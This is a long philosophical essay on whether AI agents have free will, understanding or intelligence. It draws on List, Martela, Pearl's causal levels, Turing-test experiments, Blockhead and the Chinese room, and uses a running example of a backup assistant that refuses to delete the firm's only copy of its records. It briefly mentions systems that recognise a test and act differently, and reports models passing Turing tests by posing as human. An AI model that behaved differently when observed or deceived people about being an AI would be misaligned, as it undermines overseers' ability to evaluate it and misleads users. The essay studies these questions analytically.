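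Sampling doesn't rule out choice, though. Suppose the user mentions a tested second copy and the probability of refusing drops from 0.9 to 0.1. Something in the network responded to that information before the random draw, and would have done so at temperature zero too. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) ran models on moral dilemmas at temperature zero to remove the draw as an explanation, and credited them with responding to reasons because they adjusted their judgements when the circumstances changed. But the changes included social pressure, and Porter's hypothesis would have failed only if the judgements had stayed the same, so a model that simply gave in to pressure would have counted in its favour.

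### A Minecraft player and an imaginary drone

In 2025 the philosopher Frank Martela went further than List and argued that some existing AI agents already meet the three conditions. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela considers two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictitious assassin drone. Agents of this type set themselves goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics based on the results. Martela argues that the "best (and only viable)" explanation of what both agents do is that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

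Martela calls this functional free will and told ZME Science, in *Does AI have free will?*, that an observer judges it "from the outside". He doesn't claim that the agents are conscious or that they have "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List agrees with much of this but rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will, because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate. In List's view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind.

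Martela's article is a conceptual case study. It did not test whether predictions based on goals are more accurate than other predictions, and one of its two agents doesn't exist. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that Martela thinks the cases apply broadly to current agents built on language models, but that conclusion depends on the claim that no other explanation is viable.

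That claim is too strong even for Voyager. Its harness repeatedly prompts a language model to propose the next task, so we can explain why Voyager always has a goal without mentioning what it wants. But the harness does not explain why the model proposes one task rather than another, or how it changes a plan that has failed. Goals might well provide the best explanation of those behaviors, but someone would have to compare it with rival explanations.

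### Thermostats and chess programs

A thermostat can be described as turning on the heating because it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. A chess program considers its legal moves and picks the one that scores best against its goals. If both have free will according to the explanatory test, the test seems far too easy to pass.

List replies that we should attribute choice only where doing so explains clearly more than the alternatives. We can fully explain a thermostat as a mechanical device, and we can describe the chess program as a function that maps each board position to exactly one next position. Treating either as an agent would therefore be over-interpretation. We have no workable substitute for explaining people's behavior by their beliefs and desires, and List says the same could hold for a sufficiently complex AI system.

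The reply works for the thermostat but is less convincing for the chess program. Any deterministic program, including a language model at temperature zero, is a function from one state to the next. But nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves by writing out that function position by position. The practical way is to assume that the program wants to win. List himself notes that if we need the program's goals to define the function, we may not have eliminated choice. Perhaps it is better to accept that a chess program chooses in a very narrow way, since he allows that agency can be richer or poorer.

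The test faces a bigger difficulty with language models. List mostly compares explanations that mention goals with explanations at the level of algorithms and circuits, and the ones that mention goals are easily better. But "it repeats what people usually write" and "it avoids what training penalised" are also high-level explanations, and they are just as easy to use. Our inability to follow billions of calculations therefore doesn't favour choice over imitation. The test supports choice only if goals explain the system's behaviour better than copying and habit do.

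### Commitments that belong to the system

Keshet thinks that no amount of successful prediction would be enough. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, and that such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and must regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. In his view, a language model's words also have meaning only for people, since the model learned statistical patterns in language and has no adequate connection to the things that words stand for.

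List could accept much of Keshet's conclusion. He also holds that free will is not enough for moral responsibility, and thinks that great apes plausibly have free will without being morally responsible. List and Keshet disagree about whether a model can respond to reasons at all. Keshet says it cannot, because statistical correlations govern its behaviour. But a network trained on prediction may have learned a method for weighing considerations, just as it may have learned a method for multiplying. Keshet also writes that training doesn't involve sampling, which is true of pre-training but not of reinforcement learning.

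Part of the demand for commitment is testable. Keshet gives the example of a model that asserts in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another produces a justification for breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. A tester could show the model both statements, see whether it withdraws one or finds a relevant difference between the cases, and then check whether its later decisions fit that answer.

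In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) say that a citizen committed to principles of justice would follow them even when breaking them was advantageous, unlike one who complies only out of self-interest. To test an AI system for this commitment, they suggest simulating a democratic decision and placing the system in the majority in some runs and in the minority in others, since an opportunist would favour minority rights only when it was in the minority. They acknowledge that a system might recognise the test and behave differently, and they doubt that current systems have the capacities that personhood requires.

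Their definition may be too permissive, because they would let a monitor that intercepts forbidden actions supply some of the required reliability. A filter that blocked every deletion would make the backup assistant extremely reliable at keeping files without giving it any commitment to the firm. Keshet would add that even a perfectly stable disposition might mean nothing to the system that has it. No behavioural test can show whether it means anything to the system. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that we can't demand such proof from machines when, as Kant observed, people cannot be certain of their own motives.

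### Revising ultimate ends

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, objects that his conditions describe only "functional autonomy", the flexible pursuit of fixed ends. It argues that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values (Frankfurt and Korsgaard make related demands), and that moral responsibility further requires sensitivity to norms and reflective access to reasons. The paper places all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy and warns that calling them free would let developers say "the system decided, not us". Martela answers a similar worry by arguing that blaming a dog for an attack doesn't excuse its owner.

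According to the critique, only a conscious being can revise its ultimate goals, because caring about a value involves feeling that something matters. It cites experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. Those results are evidence about how people ordinarily think of free will, but they don't show that a system without feelings would be unable to revise its goals.

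Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that describing a system as choosing could explain what it does. A system might keep a stable description of its values, revise it over time and use it to guide its actions. The values don't have to concern feelings, since an artist can live for the work and be indifferent to happiness. They compare the way training shapes those values to the way upbringing shapes a person's.

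To test whether a system revises its goals, an experimenter could give it a good argument against one of them and check whether its behaviour changes in new tasks that don't mention the argument. In control runs, the system would receive an equally insistent message that contains no good reason. If it changed its goal in both conditions, it would merely be compliant.

It is harder to establish that the revised goal was an ultimate one. Suppose the assistant stops trying to preserve data because it cares about the people whose data it holds. Its concern for those people was then the deeper goal, and preserving data was not ultimate. The same objection applies to any goal that a system revises because of a value. Ultimate ends might instead change when they conflict with one another, and a tester could look for that, but no experiment could prove that an end did not serve a deeper one. The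 claim that revision requires consciousness is even harder to establish.

### Applying the test to the backup

After a single refusal, "the assistant avoids deleting things" explains the behavior as well as "the assistant believes this is the only copy and wants the firm to keep its records", and it is simpler. By List's rule, we have no reason yet to describe the assistant as choosing.

Suppose the assistant then deletes the folder once a tested second copy exists, and refuses to discard the key that decrypts the only backup. The habit explanation needs an exception for the second copy and an extension to cover the key. The explanation from belief and desire predicts all three decisions unchanged. If the assistant also erases the only copy of some records because former customers asked the firm to, a desire to keep records no longer explains everything it does, and the best explanation is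 more likely to be that it wants to do right by the firm and its customers.

The assistant has alternatives only if the harness lets it delete files. If the harness blocks every delete command, the folder will remain whatever the assistant decides, so its presence is not evidence that the assistant chose to keep it.

The belief that the folder is the only copy causally controls the assistant's refusal only if the assistant would delete the folder without that belief. While it holds the belief, it must also keep refusing if the folder has another name or the user asks more politely. A behavioural test can change only the evidence for the belief, not the belief itself, so if the assistant still refuses after the user mentions a second copy, it may be acting from habit or may not believe the user.

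These variations cannot rule out the possibility that the model is only playing a conscientious assistant, because the character's beliefs and desires would predict the same actions either way. On Dennett's definition, there may be no further question about which is true if the model never breaks character. On List's view, the question can remain, since a good explanation is only an indicator of the capacity behind it, but answering it would take evidence other than the assistant's behaviour.

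## Theories of what it takes to understand why

The backup assistant refuses to delete the folder because, it says, the firm has no other copy. That reason is correct, but people often give correct reasons that they don't understand. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a family comes home to find that its house has burnt down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that the wiring was faulty. The boy now knows why the house burnt down, because someone reliable told him. Pritchard thinks he still doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

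The philosopher Alison Hills gives a moral example. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering that modern farming causes, and that someone believes this only because a reliable authority told them. They know that eating meat is wrong and why. But if a friend asks about eating fish, or animals raised in better conditions, they may have no answer.

Grimm thinks Pritchard sets too high a standard for the boy to count as understanding why the house burned down. If the boy grasps that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound, he understands a little, and the fire chief understands much more. Similarly, most cooks understand that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions, but someone who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can also predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect. Grimm even doubts that a child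 who didn't grasp any connection between the wiring and the fire would believe the chief's explanation, since he might only be parroting it.

These cases matter for language models because a model learns nearly everything in pre-training from people's testimony. Philosophers disagree about whether testimony can pass on understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Myles Burnyeat held that it normally can't, at least not in the way that telling someone the time of a train passes on knowledge. Others point out that when a late colleague explains herself with the word "traffic", her listeners understand at once. They understand because they already know how traffic delays people. A model that reads "never delete the only copy" could similarly understand the advice, but only if it has learned enough about copies, disks and firms to connect the advice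 to them.

### Six abilities and one question

Hills proposes six abilities that someone must have to understand why something is so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets them out using p for the fact, q for the reason, and p′ and q′ for a similar fact and its reason. In the backup case, p is that the assistant should not delete the folder, and q is that the folder holds the only copy of records the firm needs. In a similar case, p′ is that the assistant should not close the firm's storage account, and q′ is that the provider erases everything in a closed account.

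| Ability | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation of p | Follow an engineer's account of why the folder has to stay |
| Explain p in its own words | Tell this firm what it would lose, such as its unpaid invoices |
| Conclude p from q | Decide against deletion on learning that there is no other copy |
| Conclude p′ from q′ | Decide against closing the account on learning what the provider does with closed accounts |
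| Give q when told p | Name the lack of another copy when told that the folder has to stay |
| Give q′ when told p′ | Work out the danger to the files when told that the account has to stay open |

Hills treats all six abilities as necessary, though a person can have each to a greater or lesser degree. An assistant trained on enough manuals could show most of them in the original case without understanding anything. The two abilities that involve p′ and q′ are better evidence of understanding, if the tester chooses a case that manuals rarely discuss.

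Some philosophers deny that such abilities set understanding apart from ordinary knowledge. Emily Sullivan argues that even knowing a traffic light is red requires an ability, since a person who would have believed it was red whatever its colour doesn't know that it is. Christoph Kelp imagines an all-knowing being that never draws an inference, because it already knows every fact, including which facts follow from which. He thinks this being understands everything. Hills's defenders can reply that a being unable to draw inferences would know every fact but understand nothing. This reply is plausible, but the dispute depends heavily on prior opinions about whether knowing enough facts amounts to understanding.

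The philosopher James Woodward (1997) offers a more compact test. He argues that an explanation should show how the outcome would have changed under different conditions, so that anyone who has it can answer a range of "what if things had been different?" questions. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book, *Making Things Happen*, makes the possibility of intervention essential to causation and explanation. An intervention changes one thing so that any effect on the outcome has to come through that thing. A user who tells the assistant, "There's a second copy, so stop fussing and delete it", is making a poor intervention on its belief about copies, because the assistant might comply because the user sounds irritated.

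Woodward's question can test how far the assistant's understanding extends. If the second copy is on the same disk as the first, deleting one loses nothing today, but a single disk failure could destroy the other. If the second copy is a year old, the firm would lose a year of records. If someone renames the folder, nothing important changes. An assistant that had learned only "a second copy makes deletion safe" would get the first two cases wrong. The third case matters too, because understanding a reason includes knowing which changes make no difference.

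Part of the assistant's reason is not causal in the usual sense. Deleting the records causes their loss, but the firm's need for them doesn't cause the loss to be bad the way a spark causes a fire. Grimm deals with this by counting any kind of dependence as something a person can understand. For example, St Francis was good because he was benevolent, although his benevolence did not produce his goodness as a separate effect. We can still ask Woodward's question, which here is whether losing the records would matter if the firm no longer needed them.

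### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, association, intervention and counterfactuals, according to the information needed to answer them. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the levels with medical questions. "What does a symptom tell us about a disease?" is a question about association, "If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache?" is about intervention, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about a counterfactual.

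An invented example shows how the first two levels can lead to different conclusions. A firm has 100 old disks and 100 new ones. Technicians run a repair tool on 100 of the disks, mostly old ones, and then count how many disks fail within a year.

| | Failures among treated disks | Failures among untreated disks |
|---|---|---|
| Old disks | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| New disks | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
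| All disks | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

At the level of association, treatment predicts a higher chance of failure. The probability of failure given treatment, P(failure | treated), is 25 per cent, against 16 per cent without it. But treated disks failed less often among both old and new disks. They failed more often overall only because most of them were old.

The level of intervention concerns what would happen if the firm treated every disk, which Pearl writes as P(failure | do(treat)). If age is the only thing that affects both treatment and failure, we can take the failure rate for each age and weight it by the share of disks of that age:

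P(failure | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

P(failure | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25

Treating every disk would therefore reduce failures from 25 to 17.5 per cent, although treated disks failed more often.

A counterfactual question is about a particular case, such as whether an old disk that failed after treatment would have survived without it. Even a perfect experiment on old disks would not answer this. Suppose 30 per cent fail with the tool and 40 per cent fail without it. The tool might save 10 disks in every 100 and harm none, in which case this disk would have failed anyway. Or it might save 40 and ruin 30 that would otherwise have survived, in which case the tool destroyed this one. Both possibilities produce the same failure rates, so telling them apart requires knowing how the tool works.

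The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that the idea of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, which blurs the line between Pearl's second and third levels. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) also questions that boundary and proposes a narrower second level. Pearl replied that the levels differ strongly in one technical sense. The disk example partly supports him, because it shows that questions about interventions and counterfactuals can require different information even if the concepts overlap.

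### Why questioning a model about causes is hard

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes from Pearl's levels that language models cannot get beyond association. It argues that they learn only from observational data, so their apparent causal reasoning must come from regularities in the training text.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. According to the paper, the limit applies to a system without "supplementary causal knowledge", and human text is full of such knowledge. Someone who has never run an experiment can learn from a medical journal that aspirin relieves headaches, because other people ran the experiments and wrote down the results. A model can draw on the same journal. Models trained by reinforcement learning also act and receive feedback, which gives them some information about the effects of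 their own interventions.

But the same text makes a model's causal understanding hard to test. If a model correctly says that aspirin would cure a headache, or that a headache went away because of aspirin, it may be repeating a sentence it has read. Invented disks avoid this problem, since no text reports their failure rates. Textbooks do explain how to weight results by age, though, and a model could apply that method without knowing why it works.

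A better test keeps every number in the table and changes the causal story. Suppose the technicians chose which disks to treat at random, and the rows show whether a disk ran hot or cool afterwards instead of whether it was old or new. Of the 100 treated disks, 80 ran hot, while only 20 of the untreated disks did. Heat is one of the tool's effects in this story, so weighting the results by heat would remove some of the tool's harm from the comparison. The correct comparison is the unadjusted one, 25 per cent against 16, and the firm should stop using the tool. A model that had learned only the recipe would recommend the tool in both stories. Getting both right is better evidence of causal understanding, though not proof, because some textbooks cover this version too.

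### Is understanding inside the system or in what it can do?

Hills and Woodward describe what someone who understands can do. Chen and colleagues consider whether these abilities are understanding itself or only a sign of it. They first recommend specifying who understands what. In the backup case, the system could be the language model alone or the model together with a harness that lets it inspect the firm's storage. An assistant might understand why data matters to a business but not how this firm stores its files.

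They then divide theories of understanding into two main groups. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside a system, such as its representations and algorithms. (The "model" here is a model of the subject matter, not a language model.) On an ability-based account, it depends on what the system can do. Either account can add a requirement about the system's history or subjective experience. A hybrid account can require both the right internal structure and the right abilities.

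Their two programs for predicting falls show how much depends on this choice. LOOK-UP, the table of measurements, scored 83 per cent, while EQUATION, the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, scored 76 per cent.

On a model-based account, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP contains only the results of that relationship. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle raised similar doubts about machines that converse by looking up answers or following rules. But EQUATION's formula is not strictly true, and philosophers disagree about whether false beliefs can contribute to understanding. Pritchard suggests that scientists can use an idealisation without believing it, but a scientist who took one for the literal truth would understand less. Nothing in EQUATION marks its formula as an idealisation.

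Internal structure can't be enough for understanding if the system never uses it. Chen and colleagues observe that we would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if researchers found the law encoded in their brain. This is one reason to prefer an ability-based account.

On an ability-based account, the verdict depends on which abilities count. LOOK-UP is better at predicting falls for times in its table. But if the table lists only whole seconds, LOOK-UP gives no answer for a fall of 1.5 seconds, while EQUATION, with g at 9.8 metres per second squared, gives ½ × 9.8 × 1.5², or about 11.0 metres. A programmer could make LOOK-UP average the two nearest entries. For an object that meets little air resistance, these would be about 4.9 metres for one second and 19.6 for two. Their average, 12.25 metres, is too high because distance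 grows with the square of time.

The test score depends on which questions are used. Suppose the original test used only times in the table, and EQUATION remains 76 per cent accurate on other times. If more than about one question in twelve is about a time missing from the table, EQUATION gets the higher score. An ability-based account therefore has to specify how broad the relevant ability is. EQUATION's successes might justify saying that it understands falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

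The comparison changes again if understanding requires a certain kind of history. If LOOK-UP's entries came from real measurements, it has a direct connection to real falling objects, including how air affects them. That might justify saying it understands something narrow, but hardly gravity. Chen and colleagues don't say where EQUATION came from, though its accuracy suggests that real measurements somehow shaped it.

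Philosophers disagree about whether understanding depends at all on how it was acquired. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a history book full of falsehoods about the Comanche people and a dyslexic reader who happens to misread every falsehood as a truth. Kvanvig thinks the reader can come to understand the subject despite this luck. Pritchard disagrees, because he thinks understanding has to come from a reliable source or method. On Kvanvig's view, training on copied text would not by itself prevent a language model from understanding. Pritchard's view would not automatically exclude the model either, since training on mostly accurate text might be reliable enough.

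A requirement about experience doesn't help to separate the two programs, as there is no reason to suppose that either of them feels anything.

By Hills's standard, neither program understands why objects fall as they do. EQUATION can't follow an explanation or give one, and if its programmer fixed the value of g, it can't calculate how far an object would fall on the Moon. The comparison shows only that a system that stores a relationship can do more than one that stores results.

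### What the score is and what it shows

A high test score might be part of what understanding is, or only evidence of it, just as a body temperature of 39°C constitutes a fever but is only evidence of an infection. Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, who agree on all the facts about the programs LOOK-UP and EQUATION. Dr Benchmark thinks scoring well is at least part of what understanding is, and so concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks a score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and favors EQUATION because of its internal structure. Running the test again won't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what the test measures.

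Most researchers treat test scores as evidence of understanding rather than as understanding itself. They draw conclusions well beyond a test's questions, and they worry when a system fails on cases unlike its training data. They would also distrust a student who had memorised a leaked exam paper, although that student would understand the subject perfectly if understanding required only a high score.

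Good evidence that a person understands something may be poor evidence that an AI system does. Chen and colleagues give the example of the bar exam, where GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored in the top 10 per cent. A high score is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because studying for the exam usually builds other knowledge and abilities too. A model may get the same score in a different way, so inferring understanding from its score needs separate support. The same caution applies to failure. A person who can't count the letters in a word probably can't do much else with it, but a model that processes text in tokens might be able to.

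Suppose the backup assistant correctly answers every "what if?" question about the firm's storage, including unfamiliar ones. Two engineers could still disagree about whether it understands why it should keep the folder, without noticing that they are using different accounts of understanding. On a sufficiently demanding ability-based account, it does understand, and examining the network would only reveal how. On a model-based account, its answers give us reason to expect that the network represents how copies, disks and losses depend on one another. If researchers looked and found no such structure, they would have to withdraw the claim that it understands.

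### Words and their connection to the world

The grounding objection holds that a model trained only on text cannot understand what its words mean, because it has no suitable connection to the things those words stand for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A very intelligent octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict the messages, and then impersonates one of the people. It can keep up a plausible social exchange, but it fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it can't observe. Bender and Koller conclude that exposure to the form of language does not give access to meaning, which they take to be a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.

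One reply is to reject this theory of meaning and hold instead that a concept gets its meaning from its role in inference. For example, classifying something as a dog supports the conclusion that it is an animal. A model could learn many such connections from text alone. Freire and colleagues doubt that the inferential view fits language models, whose processing may not resemble the inferences it describes, but they agree that the octopus argument depends on a contested view of meaning.

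Another reply is that words do need a connection to the world, but text can supply it. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but we can still refer to him because we belong to a chain of speakers that leads back to people who did. Chen and colleagues report the argument that language models join the same chain through the people who wrote their training text. Critics answer that a model would also need perception and bodily action, or intentions to communicate.

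The octopus's failure is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a person who had only read the messages would also give poor advice about objects on an island they had never seen. The octopus lacks information about the situation, but a system can lack information and still be capable of understanding. The backup assistant can use its harness to list the firm's files and compare the copies, so its words "only copy" can depend on the state of the disks. This answers the objection about observation but not the requirement of intentions to communicate, which is part of the dispute about whether the assistant has goals of its own.

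History may still determine what a system's understanding is about. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex. The therapist has never met another patient, Alex B., who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in the same internal state. Many people would say that the therapist understands Alex and not Alex B., even though it could answer the same questions about either. Such a connection is not enough for understanding why. The backup assistant's words could refer to the firm's real files even if the assistant did not understand what difference a second copy would make.

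## Thought experiments about perfect imitation

A sceptic about the backup assistant can usually find a case it gets wrong. In several thought experiments, a machine converses as well as a person, so the sceptic can't rely on such errors. The question is whether the machine could still lack intelligence or understanding.

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known of these thought experiments in 1950. It begins as a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The interrogator tries to work out which of them is the woman, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he found too vague to discuss. He predicted that in about fifty years an average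 interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator only has to tell a person from a machine.

### What the judges noticed

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 126 students and 158 people from an online recruitment platform. Participants took turns as judge and as human witness. The judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Some models received little more than an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, served as a check that the judges could do the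 task. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports a repeat with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. The table shows how often judges picked each system as the human.

| System | Persona | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | – |
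| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

The models with a persona passed by the usual criterion, that judges do no better than chance. But judges would pick a perfect imitator as the human half the time, and they picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time. They evidently noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the human participants but drew the wrong conclusion from it, since reversing all their verdicts in those games would have made them right 73 per cent of the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) takes scores like this as a sign that an experiment was not performed correctly. That seems too harsh, since the same judges picked out the human in 77 per cent of the games against ELIZA. More likely, the judges had the wrong idea of how a machine talks.

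An experiment in Finland supports that explanation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, because models are trained on less of it and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In 36 games without a time limit, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. That is too few games to rule out that Finnish judges would be right about two-thirds of the time in the long run. In 23 exchanges, a judge explicitly treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but only 2 of those judgements were correct and 15 were wrong. In earlier games of this kind, where people imitated members of another social group, language had been the most reliable clue.

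The persona prompt makes it unclear whose skill the test measures. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. The Finnish result counts against this, at least for a newer model. Segersven and Henttonen had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions, which told the player to hesitate, forget details and avoid "textbook-like structure".

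These results are weak evidence about understanding. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the American games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants, although GPT-4.5 can write a working program and ELIZA mostly turns a user's words back into questions. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 shorter tests on six tasks, such as captioning images and associating words. A system's success at passing for human had little relation to its scores on standard measures of AI performance. Simple AI judges also spotted machines better than people did, so an imitation that fools people may still have detectable flaws.

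Losing the game is no better evidence than winning it. A machine has to lie to win, so an assistant that understood everything about the firm's records but admitted to being an AI would always lose.

### Block's table of conversations

Better judges and longer games would make the Turing test harder to pass, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a flawless performance would not guarantee intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Their machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, searches the list for one that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. It converses as sensibly as its programmers would, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all it does is match strings of text.

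Nobody could build this table. Suppose every message has 20 words and the vocabulary has 10,000. Each of the 20 positions can hold any of 10⁴ words, so the number of possible messages is

(10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

which is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these messages are gibberish. But if just one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁰ would remain, and a good reply depends on the earlier messages as well as the latest one. If any sensible message could follow any other, a user who sent five of them could produce (10⁴⁰)⁵ = 10²⁰⁰ different sequences, each of which would need its own entry.

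A definition has to hold in imaginary cases too, so anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly must accept that Blockhead is intelligent, even though its table is impossible. Likewise, a purely ability-based account of understanding implies that such a machine could understand the firm's storage. A large enough table would contain a correct answer to every "what if?" question about it, including questions about the second copy on the same disk and the former customers who want their data erased. A defender of this account can't reply that the understanding belongs to the programmers who wrote the entries, because the account is supposed to ignore where the machine's abilities came from.

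Block's argument does not show that feasible machines work like Blockhead. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro compares Llama 3.1 70B, which is about 140 gigabytes, with its training text, which he puts at 4 to 15 terabytes. The model is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text, so it cannot store all of it word for word, although it does memorise some passages, such as the opening of *Harry Potter*. It also cannot store replies to conversations that nobody has had yet.

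Gilestro, a neurobiologist, concludes that any real machine able to pass a rigorous Turing test must be doing something more interesting than looking up answers. That is right, but it leaves many possibilities, including simple shortcuts. ELIZA can also reply to all 10⁸⁰ messages, using only a handful of rules, because its replies can be vague. LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, needed only a rule for averaging its entries to answer questions that were not in it. A long run of specific, correct answers to questions that few people ask makes such shortcuts an unlikely explanation. The rarity of the questions matters because real users don't pick messages at random from the 10⁴⁰ sensible ones, so a table of the million most common questions about backups might satisfy most of a firm's staff.

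### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program would not give a machine understanding, even if the program produced convincing answers. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese characters, which are meaningless shapes to him. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules for matching shapes with other shapes and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept. He does everything that a computer running the program would do, yet he understands no Chinese.

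Searle later set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs are formal, meaning that they operate on symbols according to their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

The room is there to support the third step. Most critics accept that Searle would not understand Chinese and deny that this supports it.

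According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the boxes, and it is the whole system that understands. Gilestro adds that no single neuron understands language either, so if a system could understand only what its parts understood, people would understand nothing. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the steps in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know what the characters meant.

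That answer assumes that Searle would know about any understanding in himself. Patients who have had the main connection between the halves of their brain cut give some reason to doubt this. In an earlier version of the paper, Gilestro describes an experiment that showed the word "walk" to only the right half of such a patient's brain. The patient got up and walked. The left half, which controls speech and had not seen the word, explained that he wanted a drink. One part of him had understood the word, while the part that could talk about it had not. So even if Searle sincerely said he didn't understand Chinese, that would not settle whether some process he was carrying out did. The case does not refute him, though, because both halves are living brain tissue, and Searle held that brains produce understanding through their biology, much as stomachs digest.

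Defenders of the robot reply accept that symbols alone are not enough for understanding, and propose connecting them to the world. If the program ran in a robot with cameras and arms, its word for "hamburger" would depend on actual hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him in the room as more meaningless symbols, and that he would move the robot's arms without knowing it. The backup assistant has a similar connection through a harness that lets it inspect the disks, but Searle would say that a list of files is just more text. His response shows that the connection does not help the man in the room understand, but according to the systems reply, the man's understanding is not the kind that matters.

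Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese room persuades people through its picture of a clerk turning the pages of a fixed rulebook. That was a fair picture of AI in 1980, when programmers wrote the rules and symbols were related to one another only as the rules stated. Neural networks learn from data and come to represent related things in related ways. Kim concludes that the old picture no longer supports the claim that AI systems lack understanding, but does not conclude that neural networks have it.

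Searle could update the thought experiment by replacing the rulebook with a trained network's weights, which are a long list of numbers, and doing the arithmetic by hand. Llama 3.1 70B needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 140 billion. At one operation a second without sleep, Searle would need over 4,400 years to produce a single token, which may be only part of a word. His first step still holds, since the arithmetic is as formal as the rulebook was. But it is much less obvious what we should expect him to notice about a sentence's meaning at that pace. The update leaves the argument's logic intact but weakens the intuition behind its third step.

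### Copies made for an audience

Block and Searle argue that perfect behaviour would not prove that a machine was intelligent or understood anything. Behaviour could still be good evidence, as it is with people. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober give a reason to think that behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness in machines built to resemble us.

Their reason comes from mimicry in nature. Wasps have yellow and black stripes, and birds learn to leave striped insects alone. Many hoverflies have no sting but have the same stripes because of their effect on birds. Suppose a meadow holds 100 wasps, all striped, and 100 harmless flies, of which 2 are striped by chance. A striped insect is then a wasp in 100 cases out of 102, or 98 per cent. If mimicry spreads until 80 of the flies are striped, the figure falls to 100 out of 180, or 56 per cent, which is hardly more than the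 50 per cent a bird could assume without looking at the stripes.

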